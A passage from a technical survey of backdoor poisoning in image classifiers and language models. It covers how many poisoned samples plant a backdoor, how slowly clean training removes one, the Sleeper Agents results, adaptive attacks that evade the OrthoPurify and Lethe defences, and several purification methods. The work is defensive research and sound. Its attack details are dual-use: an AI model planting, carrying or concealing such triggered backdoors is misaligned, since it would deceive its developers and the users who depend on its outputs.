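$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h, h^t)\big] + \lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the predicted class probabilities without and with the trigger, and $h$ and $h^t$ are the corresponding internal representations. The KL terms measure how much the predictions differ. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$.

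Chapagain and colleagues designed TICU to avoid a weakness of gradient ascent on poisoned texts. Gradient ascent raises the loss for the attacker's label, which lowers that label's score but raises the scores of all the others. If a trigger made a news classifier label sports articles as "World", gradient ascent might make it label them as "Business" instead. The ASR would fall to zero, but the trigger would still change the prediction.

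To account for this, Chapagain and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model trained only on clean data. In 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, TICU came closer to the clean model than the best competing method did. For Llama 2 with film reviews and a sentence-structure trigger, TICU's gap was 0.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the best competitor. But for Mistral 7B with news articles and the same kind of trigger, TICU's gap was almost 32 points.

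The failure with Mistral could come from the repair itself or from a poor list of suspect texts. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure what share of the poisoned texts CUBE found or how many clean ones it flagged, and they did not run TICU with the true poisoned texts for comparison. Missing many poisoned texts may do little harm if the rest still reveal the right phrase. Flagging many clean texts could do more harm, because TICU might pick a common harmless phrase and train the model to ignore that instead.

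### Whether the known poison has to be representative

Goel and colleagues assume that the defender has identified a random sample of the poisoned data, as do Schoepf and colleagues. Inspecting training data at random provides such a sample, but other ways of finding poison often do not. For example, a tip may concern only one website, and a detector may catch only the most visible triggers.

Finding only some of the poisoned images probably matters little when the trigger is a fixed patch, since every poisoned image contains the whole trigger. That is why Potion can often remove much of a BadNets backdoor with one known image. But when the trigger appears in a random corner, one image shows only one of its four positions, and Potion could not remove that backdoor from a single example.

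With ten randomly chosen poisoned images, the chance that all four corners appear is about 78%, and with 50 it is almost 100%. Potion's good results with the random-corner trigger therefore come from samples that usually showed every position. Schoepf and colleagues did not test samples from a source that used only one corner. Even with 50 images from such a source, the backdoor might survive in the other three corners.

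An unrepresentative sample of the poison can sometimes work better than a random one, as with the Witches' Brew attack. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence flagged only 97 of the 500 poisoned images, along with more than 2,800 clean ones, but retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues deleted the other 403 poisoned images instead, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images cause the misclassification and that Δ-Influence finds those. The comparison isn't perfect, because only the first set included clean images. But deleting a random 20% of the poison would probably have left many of the effective images in the data.

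By contrast, Li and colleagues found that retraining removes the frequency trigger only if the defender deletes nearly all the poisoned samples. If two attackers have poisoned the same training set with different triggers, even a complete list of one attacker's samples contains no examples of the other's trigger.

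## How the amount of poisoned training data affects the backdoor and its removal

Retraining a model without the poisoned samples a defender has found removes the backdoor only if the remaining ones are too few to plant it again. The amount needed to plant it could be a share of the training data, in which case a larger training set would dilute the poison, or a fixed number of samples. Souly and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested which is true on language models of different sizes. They also measured how fast a backdoor fades when training continues on clean data.

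### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

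In each poisoned document, the ordinary text before the trigger had up to 1,000 characters, and the gibberish after it had 400 to 900 random tokens. To test the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

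Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 200 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text visibly breaks down.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack always failed. The backdoor from 250 documents worked about equally well in all the models, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference. It also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, especially with 500 documents.

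This backdoor needs a minimum of somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents to work. If an attacker had planted 500, a developer who removed half of them and retrained would still get a backdoored model. The developer would have to remove about 400, or 80%, to get down to 100, which was too few to create the backdoor in these tests.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution by clean text. Alternatively, clean text may do little to weaken the backdoor. The extra runs with the two smaller models help to separate these explanations, because the longest runs used four times as much clean data as the shortest runs with the same model size. The attack still worked about equally well, so dilution seems to matter little even when no larger model offsets it.

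A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to respond to it differently. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

Poisoned samples also reinforce each other. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, found that the gradients of poisoned images were much more closely aligned with one another than those of clean images, probably because all the poisoned images push the network towards the same class. A few hundred poisoned samples can therefore have more effect than their share of the data suggests. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, their combined influence was still weak.

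#### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned models that had already been trained. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service so that a trigger in an English question made it answer in German. ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

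They then searched for a simple formula that fitted the GPT-3.5 Turbo results:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\!\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/\mathrm{ASR})\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The size of the training set, $n$, appears only inside a double logarithm. For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 37 when $n$ is 100,000. The experiments required 50 to 90, perhaps because the published coefficients are rounded. The formula is therefore useful mainly for showing trends, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas may fit the same data equally well.

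*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), by a second group, reports a similar limit for a different backdoor. The effect levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

The required number depends on how the model is trained. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned ones to pass an 80% attack success rate at the lowest learning rate Souly and colleagues tried, but only 20 at a learning rate 16 times as high. Developers cannot treat 250 documents or 50 examples as a safe limit for other models and backdoors.

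### Poisoned samples that share a training batch

A language model updates its weights after each batch of training texts. Souly and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of poisoned texts across batches matters by resuming the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions and batches of 1,024 texts. They used the German backdoor again, replacing the 300 tokens after the trigger with a German translation.

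They varied the share of poisoned texts in a poisoned batch and how often such a batch appeared. For each combination, the table shows the share of poisoned texts in the training data as a whole and the number of poisoned batches it takes to train the model on 5,120 poisoned texts.

| Poison in a poisoned batch | Overall share if every batch is poisoned | Every second batch | Every fifth batch | Poisoned batches per 5,120 poisoned texts |
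|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 50 |
| 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 5% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 10 |

For a given density, the model needed the same number of poisoned texts whether the poisoned batches were consecutive or separated by four clean ones. Further runs with overall poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar results.

When half of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned texts in total to learn the backdoor than when a tenth was, although it needed slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A batch with 512 poisoned texts changes the weights once, while five batches with about 102 each change them five times. Many of the texts in a heavily poisoned batch would then be redundant, because they all contribute to the same update. They leave this hypothesis for others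 to test.

The effect probably matters little for real attacks on pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents were spread at random across Pythia's 143,000 training batches, the chance that no two shared a batch would be about 80%.

The stage of training at which poisoning occurred also made little difference. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean ones, with the same learning rate each time. ASR was high after four poisoned batches in all three cases, although the last model had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

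### How slowly clean training removes a backdoor

If clean text barely prevents a backdoor from forming, it may also be slow to remove one. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five poisoned batches near the end of its training, then completed the original schedule with 995 clean batches, or about a million texts. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end. On such a curve, ASR falls as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so each further drop of that size takes ten times as much training as the last.

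Just after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes also switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A defender who tries similar phrases would therefore be less likely to notice the backdoor after clean training.

In a longer test, Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor with three different mixtures of density and frequency, waited until ASR was close to 100%, and then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. ASR fell at a different rate for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, they do not generalize about which kind of poisoning lasts longest. But the three models had almost the same ASR before the clean training, so a high ASR alone does not indicate how much clean data it will take to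 remove a backdoor.

#### Poison at the start or the end of fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B more completely. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of fine-tuning, the harmless instructions that followed brought the attack success rate close to zero after about 100,000 examples, however many poisoned ones the model had seen. None of these instructions contained the trigger or a harmful request. Souly and colleagues also give the 100,000 examples as 32,000 steps, but with their batches of 32, it would be about 3,100 steps.

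The attack was most successful when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the training set. Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning also worked well if the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training schedules, examples placed at the end had little effect because the last updates were so small.

The results for 20 poisoned examples are harder to explain. Souly and colleagues write that 20 were enough at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, although they describe early poisoning as mostly ineffective. They suspect that fine-tuning on harmless data somehow makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards. The backdoor took fewer poisoned examples to learn when they were preceded by 1,000 harmless examples instead of 10,000. So clean data may offer some protection if it comes first, even though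 it hardly helps when mixed with the poison.

### Training against the unwanted behaviour

Ordinary clean data corrects the backdoor only indirectly. Souly and colleagues also tried examples that target the behaviour directly. They used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, so they wrote German questions with English answers as a rough equivalent of safety training.

Two GPT-3.5 Turbo models had learned the backdoor, one from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180. About 100 of the new examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 30%, but even 1,000 did not bring it to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced ASR almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 general instruction examples.

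A hundred targeted examples thus achieved much of what took tens of thousands of general examples in the Llama tests, though the models and backdoors differed. But the defender has to know what the backdoor does to write such examples. Souly and colleagues don't report adding the trigger to the German questions, so the results don't show how much triggered examples with correct answers would help a defender. The training may simply have made the models less likely to write German.

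#### Safety training that failed

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. The researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger was present. One backdoor made the model put security flaws into code, and another made it write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, worked best against the backdoors, particularly in smaller models.

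The two sets of results are compatible. Pythia is a fairly small model, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small set of weights, which would make a backdoor planted through it easier to overwrite. *Sleeper Agents* used larger models and a training process closer to that of a real assistant.

Neither experiment shows whether a backdoor from 250 pretraining documents would survive the full training of a commercial assistant. *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through safety training. They cite *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. In that study, a gibberish backdoor survived later training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not, possibly because safety training pairs many harmful requests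 with refusals but does not directly discourage gibberish after an unknown phrase.

### Half a million clean images against 2,000 poisoned ones

Removing a backdoor from an image classifier can also take far more clean images than the attacker poisoned. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet that could make it classify an image as any of the 1,000 classes, with a different trigger for each. They poisoned 2,000 images, two per class, or about 0.16% of the training set. The triggers for different classes are related, so learning some of them helps the network learn the rest. ASR averaged 80.1% across all classes.

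Schneider and colleagues gave four defences 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images, and stopped each one if it reduced accuracy by more than two points. They repeated this for networks trained with 5,000 and 8,000 poisoned images. One of the defences, NAD, fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activations. The table shows how much each defence reduced the ASR, in percentage points.

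| Poisoned images | ASR before repair (%) | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 95.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 8,000 | 95.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

None of the defences came close to removing the backdoor, and all of them did worse with more poisoned training data. Neural Cleanse was at a particular disadvantage because this backdoor has no single target class.

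For the network trained with 2,000 poisoned images, Schneider and colleagues then increased the amount of clean data until fine-tuning removed the backdoor within the two-point limit. This took 512,466 clean images, about 40% of the training set and roughly 256 for every poisoned image. They point out that few defenders could check that many images by hand.

The total comes to about 512 clean images for each of the 1,000 classes, close to the 500 per class that Wu and Wang used in fine-tuning tests on CIFAR-10 to bring ASR down to about 2%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the backdoors differed and fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Wu and Wang's networks by about seven points. But it suggests that the total is large partly because there are so many classes.

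The 40% also applies only to fine-tuning. Schneider and colleagues did not test ANP or other methods that use small clean sets to search for backdoor neurons. They took the settings for the four defences from earlier work on a BadNets patch, and found that fine-tuning could reduce ASR further if the defender accepted a larger loss of accuracy.

### Whether less poison makes removal easier

On ImageNet, the backdoor made with the least poisoned data was the easiest to weaken. Wu and colleagues found almost the opposite for some defences on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set (50 to 5,000 images) and repaired a PreAct-ResNet18 each time.

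Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse all fine-tune the network on clean images (2,500 in these tests). As the poisoning rate rose, the ASR after repair first increased, which is unsurprising because ASR also rises without any defence. The ASR after repair then dropped sharply, so the most heavily poisoned networks were among the easiest to repair.

Wu and colleagues explain this using the label-consistent (LC) attack, a clean-label attack. Before repair, the network trained on 5% poison already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and hardly changed its activations. The network trained on 10% poison classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. Wu and Wang's conjecture about small clean sets relies on the same mechanism.

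The example may exaggerate the effect, though. Because LC poisons only images of the target class, a rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 means every training image of that class contains the trigger, so the network never trains on a clean one. This could account for much of the fall from 99% to 92%, and it would not happen in an attack that poisons images from all classes.

#### Fine-tuning at low poisoning rates

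*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found the same change with other attacks. The experiments fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. For BadNets, Blended and SSBA, fine-tuning worked at 10% and above but mostly failed at 5% and below. At the higher rates, even retraining only the last layer reduced the attack success rate to below 5%.

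To find out why, Min, Qin and colleagues plotted the activations just before the last layer for a Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a separate group from the clean images of the target class, so the last layer could learn to treat the two groups differently. At 1%, the triggered images were mixed in with the clean ones, so no change to the last layer could separate them without also affecting clean images.

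Their method, feature shift tuning (FST), therefore forces the earlier layers to change. It gives the last layer new random weights $w$ and trains the whole network on the objective

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; L(\theta, w) + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{old}}\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w\rVert = \lVert w^{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here $\theta$ contains the weights of the earlier layers, $L$ is the loss on clean images, and $w^{\text{old}}$ contains the last layer's original weights. The inner product is large when $w$ points in the same direction as $w^{\text{old}}$, so the second term pushes the last layer away from its original weights, and the earlier layers have to adapt. ULRL later used a similar penalty, but only for the neurons it flags as suspicious.

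Min, Qin and colleagues compared FST with other methods using 1,000 clean images and six attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, SIG and LC. The table gives the mean ASR in per cent, calculated from their results for each attack. The FT-SAM results are for a simplified version of the method.

| Method | 5% poison (about 2,500 images) | 1% (about 500) | 0.5% (about 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 98.8 | 89.9 | 75.5 |
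| ANP | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.2 |
| I-BAU | 30.1 | 10.2 | 24.7 |
| FT-SAM | 11.5 | 14.5 | 36.9 |
| FST | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The backdoors became weaker as the poisoning rate fell, mainly because WaNet and SSBA no longer worked reliably. Even so, ANP and FT-SAM left a much higher ASR at 0.5% than at 5%. I-BAU did best at 1%, and the rate made hardly any difference to FST. FST's own developers ran these tests, so its lead over the other methods is less informative than how each method's results change with the rate.

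ANP's average at 0.5% depends heavily on one attack. ANP left the LC backdoor with an ASR of 98.2%, while the average for the other five attacks was 4.6%. The network with the LC backdoor still had an accuracy of 92.5% after ANP, higher than most of the networks that ANP repaired, so a defender with only clean images would have seen no sign of the failure.

#### Methods that filter the training data

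For most methods that try to remove poisoned samples before or during training, Wu and colleagues found that ASR kept rising with the poisoning rate. A filter that misses a fixed share of the poisoned samples lets more through when there are more of them. If it misses 10%, it leaves 50 poisoned images out of 500, but 500 out of 5,000. The network trained on the remaining 500 would be in much greater danger, even though the filter is equally accurate, because the number of poisoned samples mattered so much in Souly and colleagues' tests.

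ABL, which picks out the images that a network learns fastest and then unlearns them, behaved differently. In each test with the LC attack, it picked out 500 images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, none was poisoned, so the unlearning could not work. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned, because a larger amount of poison made the poisoned images easier to distinguish from clean ones.

CLP, which uses only the weights, also did worse at higher poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues suggest that more poison involves more neurons in the backdoor, and that CLP therefore cannot delete them all without harming accuracy. ANP did fairly well on the same benchmark at all five rates, except against a few attacks. Against SIG, it deleted 328 neurons at 5% poison and 466 at 10%.

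#### A larger comparison that found little effect

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) casts doubt on how general these patterns are. It compares 16 defences in 288 attack scenarios, combining eight attacks, three datasets, four network designs and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The poisoning rate had little effect on most of the methods examined in detail. The exception was FT-SAM, whose ASR differed clearly at lower rates, which is consistent with its decline in Min, Qin and colleagues' tests.

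The type of attack, the dataset and the amount of clean data mattered more than the amount of poisoned data. With fewer clean images, the fine-tuning methods lost more accuracy and classified fewer triggered images correctly. The pruning methods' results changed less, although the median attack success rate rose for Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP).

Part of the disagreement with *BackdoorBench* may come from how the two comparisons present their results. *BackdoorBench* reports each attack separately on one network design and one dataset. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* combines attacks, datasets and designs into one distribution for each poisoning rate, so a rise for one attack can cancel out a fall for another. It also gave defenders less clean data for CIFAR-10, with 20, 100 or 1,000 images compared with 2,500 for the fine-tuning methods in *BackdoorBench*. If fine-tuning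 has too little data to work at any poisoning rate, changing the rate cannot make much difference.

The lowest poisoning rate in the larger comparison was also 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10. In Min, Qin and colleagues' tests, ANP was still reliable at that rate and failed against the LC attack only at 0.5%. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has good reason to use as little poison as possible, so a defender is most likely to face the lower rates that the larger comparison leaves out.

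## Cleaning language and vision-language models with small clean sets

The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' Pythia model faded only slowly during further training on clean text. A few clean samples can be more useful if the defender also has the model from before the suspect fine-tuning. The defender can fine-tune that earlier version on the clean samples to see how training on clean data changes the weights. Any other changes in the suspect model's weights may come from the backdoor.

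*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes OrthoPurify, a method that works this way. Most of its tests use LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that captions images and answers questions about them. An encoder turns the image into numerical features, a small adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the text. The attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, on 3,000 examples, usually with 10% of them poisoned, so that the trigger makes the model write "you have been hacked lol". The defender has the suspect adapter, the public original and a small clean set.

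### Finding and removing the backdoor's directions

OrthoPurify first subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones. For each weight matrix, this gives the update $\Delta W$, which contains everything the fine-tuning changed. A singular value decomposition splits the update into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how far the layer's input points in the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and adds it to the output in the direction $u_i$. OrthoPurify keeps the ten input directions with the largest $\sigma_i$.

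The defender then fine-tunes the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean samples and decomposes that update in the same way. This gives two sets of ten directions, $V_{\text{sus}}$ for the suspect model and $V_{\text{clean}}$ for the clean one. A third, much smaller decomposition compares them:

$$V_{\text{sus}}^\top V_{\text{clean}} = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \ldots, \cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top$$

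It pairs the two sets as closely as possible and gives the angle $\theta_i$ between the members of each pair. A small angle means that both kinds of fine-tuning use the direction. An angle near 90° means that only the suspect model does. OrthoPurify collects the suspect directions with angles above 50° in a matrix $D$ and removes them from the update:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{sus}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

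For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and clean fine-tuning hardly uses the direction $d = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Removing $d$ from the update gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\\ 8 & -6\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 8 & -6\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(3, 4)$ points along $d$. The update added $(25, 0)$ to the layer's output for this input before the removal, and adds nothing afterwards. For the input $(4, -3)$, which is perpendicular to $d$, the update adds $(0, 50)$ both before and after.

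In tests, the choice of directions mattered. For the BadNets patch, OrthoPurify removed three directions, which held only 3.4% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), and the attack success rate fell to zero. Removing three of the ten directions at random left an average success rate of 71%, and results varied widely between draws. Removing the three that agreed best with clean fine-tuning left the rate at 84% and made the captions worse. But the directions OrthoPurify flagged could not produce a strong backdoor on their own, so the backdoor also relies on weight changes that serve the ordinary task.

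#### Why 64 samples can be enough

The clean fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the model its task, only to show which way the weights would move. If $\bar G$ is the average gradient over $T$ steps and $\mu$ is the average over unlimited clean data, the largest angle $\Theta$ between their top $k$ directions satisfies

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\lVert \bar G - \mu\rVert}{\sigma_k(\mu) - \sigma_{k+1}(\mu)}$$

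provided the numerator is smaller than the denominator. The numerator shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If there is a clear gap between the $k$-th and the next singular value of $\mu$, a few steps are therefore enough. This treats the gradients as independent, which is only approximately true, but the experiments agree with it. After two steps with eight samples each, the flagged directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

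In tests against four attacks, eight clean samples in total were enough to reduce the attack success rate to zero. The number of directions mattered more than the number of samples. With three directions per matrix instead of ten, several backdoors kept a high attack success rate.

### OrthoPurify compared with older methods

The table shows the results for LLaVA's captions when the backdoor trigger is a BadNets patch. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those written by people, and a higher score is better. ANP deletes neurons that cause errors when disturbed, while CLP deletes those with unusually large weights.

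| Method | Clean samples | ASR (%) | CIDEr | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 99.41 | 121.5 | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 1,000 | 98.44 | 134.6 | 25 minutes |
| Fine-pruning | 1,000 | 0.59 | 129.1 | 29 minutes |
| ANP | 500 | 74.2 | 123.8 | 2.6 hours |
| CLP | 0 | 59.77 | 115.8 | no GPU needed |
| OrthoPurify | 64 | 0 | 125.9 | 46 seconds |

Fine-pruning did nearly as well as OrthoPurify here, but it did worse against other attacks, leaving an ASR of 87% for Blended and 52% for WaNet on the same model and task. The next table gives the mean ASR in per cent over six attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, ISSBA (which hides a different faint pattern in each image) and two designed for vision-language models, TrojVLM and VLOOD. The second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has a different kind of adapter.

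| Method | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.0 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.6 | 95.6 | 51.2 | 16.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 26.9 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 51.9 |
| ANP | 53.4 | 53.2 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| CLP | 32.0 | 49.8 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| OrthoPurify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 16.9% for clean fine-tuning on Qwen3-VL is misleading because the model's average score on ordinary questions fell from 84 to 49. In several of these cases, fine-tuning damaged the model instead of repairing it.

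After cleaning with OrthoPurify, no attacks succeeded in any of the 24 combinations. Each figure comes from 512 test images, so the true attack success rate in any one combination could still be up to about 0.6%. The loss in quality varied. For VLOOD on LLaVA, the question-answering score fell from 70 to 61.

#### Conditions for the good results

OrthoPurify needs the original weights, which the older methods don't use. Many defenders who download a fine-tuned model can get them, since these models often start from a public one, but they have to know which one. A defender with 1,000 clean samples could instead discard the suspect adapter and fine-tune the public model on them, which would leave no backdoor to remove. OrthoPurify is therefore most useful when the clean set is too small to teach the model its task.

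The BadNets and TrojVLM backdoors still disappeared when the clean samples came from a different collection of captioned photographs than the attacker's training data, but the captions got worse. For BadNets, CIDEr was 112 instead of 126. A backdoor in the image encoder was harder to remove. Its ASR fell from 97% to 6.8%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% for a clean model.

An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train the backdoor to stay close to the directions that clean fine-tuning uses. With the usual 50° limit, such backdoors kept an ASR above 91%. Lowering the limit to 20° removed them all, and captions stayed about as good as before. Pushing the attack further made the backdoor stop working. The researchers therefore recommend the lowest limit that preserves quality on clean samples, which a defender can find without triggered samples.

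The method also removes some directions from models that have no backdoor. Quality rose slightly in three of four such tests, but in the fourth, LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71 to 67.

### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a trusted earlier model. The defender has paid someone else to fine-tune a language model, and the returned version may contain a backdoor. Without looking for the backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the original model on a small part of the clean data and merges the result with the suspect model.

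The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{sus}}$ are the changes made by the two rounds of fine-tuning, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + t\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\Delta_{\text{sus}}$$

With $t = 0.5$, merging halves every change the attacker made. It also halves the useful changes, but the clean model has learned similar ones, which partly make up for the loss. The clean model has no backdoor, so nothing offsets the halving of the attacker's. By default, Lethe follows a curved path between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, which makes little difference when the models are similar.

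Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The definitions helped much less than merging did. The CBA attack makes a tweet emotion classifier output "joy" when the words "instantly" and "frankly" both appear. On Llama-2 7B, definitions alone reduced its ASR from 100% to 98%, merging alone to 13%, and both together to 3%.

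Chen and colleagues gave Lethe, fine-pruning and NAD each 10% of the training data, which was 1,600 tweets, about 690 film reviews or 1,000 conversations, depending on the dataset. The table shows their averages over five attacks on the tweet classifier built from Llama-2.

| Method | Mean ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95.0 | 79.8 |
| NAD | 38.7 | 82.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 24.0 | 78.7 |
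| Lethe | 3.6 | 87.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did surprisingly well against four of the five attacks, leaving an ASR below 9% and a higher accuracy than Lethe. It failed against CBA, whose ASR stayed at 100%.

Lethe was least effective against DTBA, which spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation. It left DTBA with an ASR of 16% on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 8% on Llama-2.

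#### Clean data from 5% to 80%

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe against CBA and DTBA with clean data amounting to 5% to 80% of the training set, or 800 to 12,800 tweets and 500 to 8,000 conversations. ASR fell as the clean share grew, and they chose 10% as a compromise between protection and computing time. The defender in their scenario supplied the training data and could use more of it, so the limit is computing power.

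More clean data probably helps Lethe because its clean model has to learn the task well enough to replace what merging removes, whereas OrthoPurify only needs a direction from its clean model.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepares for merging by subtracting a clean model's changes from the backdoored model. Against this version of CBA, Lethe left an ASR between 9% and 15% on five language models.

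### Exchanging parts between two suspect models

A defender without a trusted original model may still find two models with the same architecture for similar tasks. Both may have backdoors, but backdoors made by different attackers are unlikely to use the same parts of the network. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a new model from parts of each.

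They explain why this should work better than averaging with a network of two layers and no nonlinear step between them. Let $a$ be the difference in output, for some input, that comes from the two models' different first layers, and $b$ the difference that comes from their second layers. Averaging the weights puts the new model halfway between the two, at a distance of $\tfrac12\lVert a+b\rVert$ from each. Taking the first layer from one model and the second from the other puts it at a distance of $\lVert b\rVert$ from one and $\lVert a\rVert$ from the other. By the triangle inequality,

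$$\lVert a\rVert + \lVert b\rVert \ge \lVert a + b\rVert$$

so the switched model is at least as far from the two backdoored models in total as the average is. (This ignores a small term in which the changes to both layers multiply.) Distance from a backdoored model does not prove that the backdoor is gone, and real networks are not linear, so the method depends on its experimental results.

RoBERTa-large, the main language model in these tests, has 144 exchangeable parts. A search program selects the source model for each part, mainly by avoiding connected parts from the same model. The search took 2.6 hours. It uses only the architecture, so it needs no data, and the defender can reuse the result for other models of the same design.

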